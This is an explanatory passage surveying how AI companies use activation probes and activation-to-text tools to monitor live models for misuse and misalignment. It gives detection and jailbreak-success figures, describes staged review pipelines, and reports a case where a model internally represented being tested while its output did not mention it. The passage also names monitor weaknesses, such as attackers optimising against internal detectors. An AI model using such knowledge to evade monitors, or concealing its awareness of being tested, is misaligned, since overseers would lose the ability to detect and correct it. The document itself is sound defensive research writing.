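AI companies already run activation monitors on live models, mostly as an early stage in a series of checks. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* presents its work as a case study for developers who want to use probes against misuse. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a research summary on the forum LessWrong, compares this work with a similar system from Anthropic. Both systems run a probe first and send suspicious cases to a language model. Anthropic's probe reads all layers and classifies the prompt and reply together, while Google DeepMind's reads one middle layer and classifies only the input. In Google DeepMind's tests on offensive cyber requests, existing jailbreaks succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method.

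OpenAI uses activation monitors both for customers and for its own agents. Its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 describes classifiers that read the activations of two versions, Sol and Terra, and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. The safeguards as a whole sometimes interfere with harmless users, so ChatGPT offers to retry the prompt on a less capable model, and a false alarm then does less harm. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) places activation probes in the first stage of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

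The most detailed recent results come from Reflection AI. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to read the activations of the company's Beam model at every token and keep a running summary. They divided each agent session into chunks, such as a request or an action, and labelled each chunk separately. The network's score can therefore rise at a harmful request, fall if the model refuses, and rise again if the model later starts to help.

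With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text. The probe's training labels were made by the same procedure as the test labels, which probably helped it. Even so, the result suggests that a second check that uses more compute isn't always more accurate. With 64 simultaneous users, the probe slowed Beam's text generation by only 0.6%, though it ran on an extra graphics processor.

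Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that human testers had adapted to Beam, and estimated that the probe would cut the attacks' success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. They counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point before the reply ended, by which time some harmful text may have reached the user. Attackers who optimise against internal detectors can weaken them, so operators shouldn't assume that an untested monitor is robust.

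No company appears to have described a production monitor that uses arrival or settling layers. Recent work at Anthropic instead translates activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested, but its output didn't mention this. Writing each description takes many forward passes of a language model, so the method is better suited to examining flagged cases than to screening every token.

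Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic now runs monitors in production based on tools that translate activations into text. The need for them is growing because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. But Lindsey adds that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
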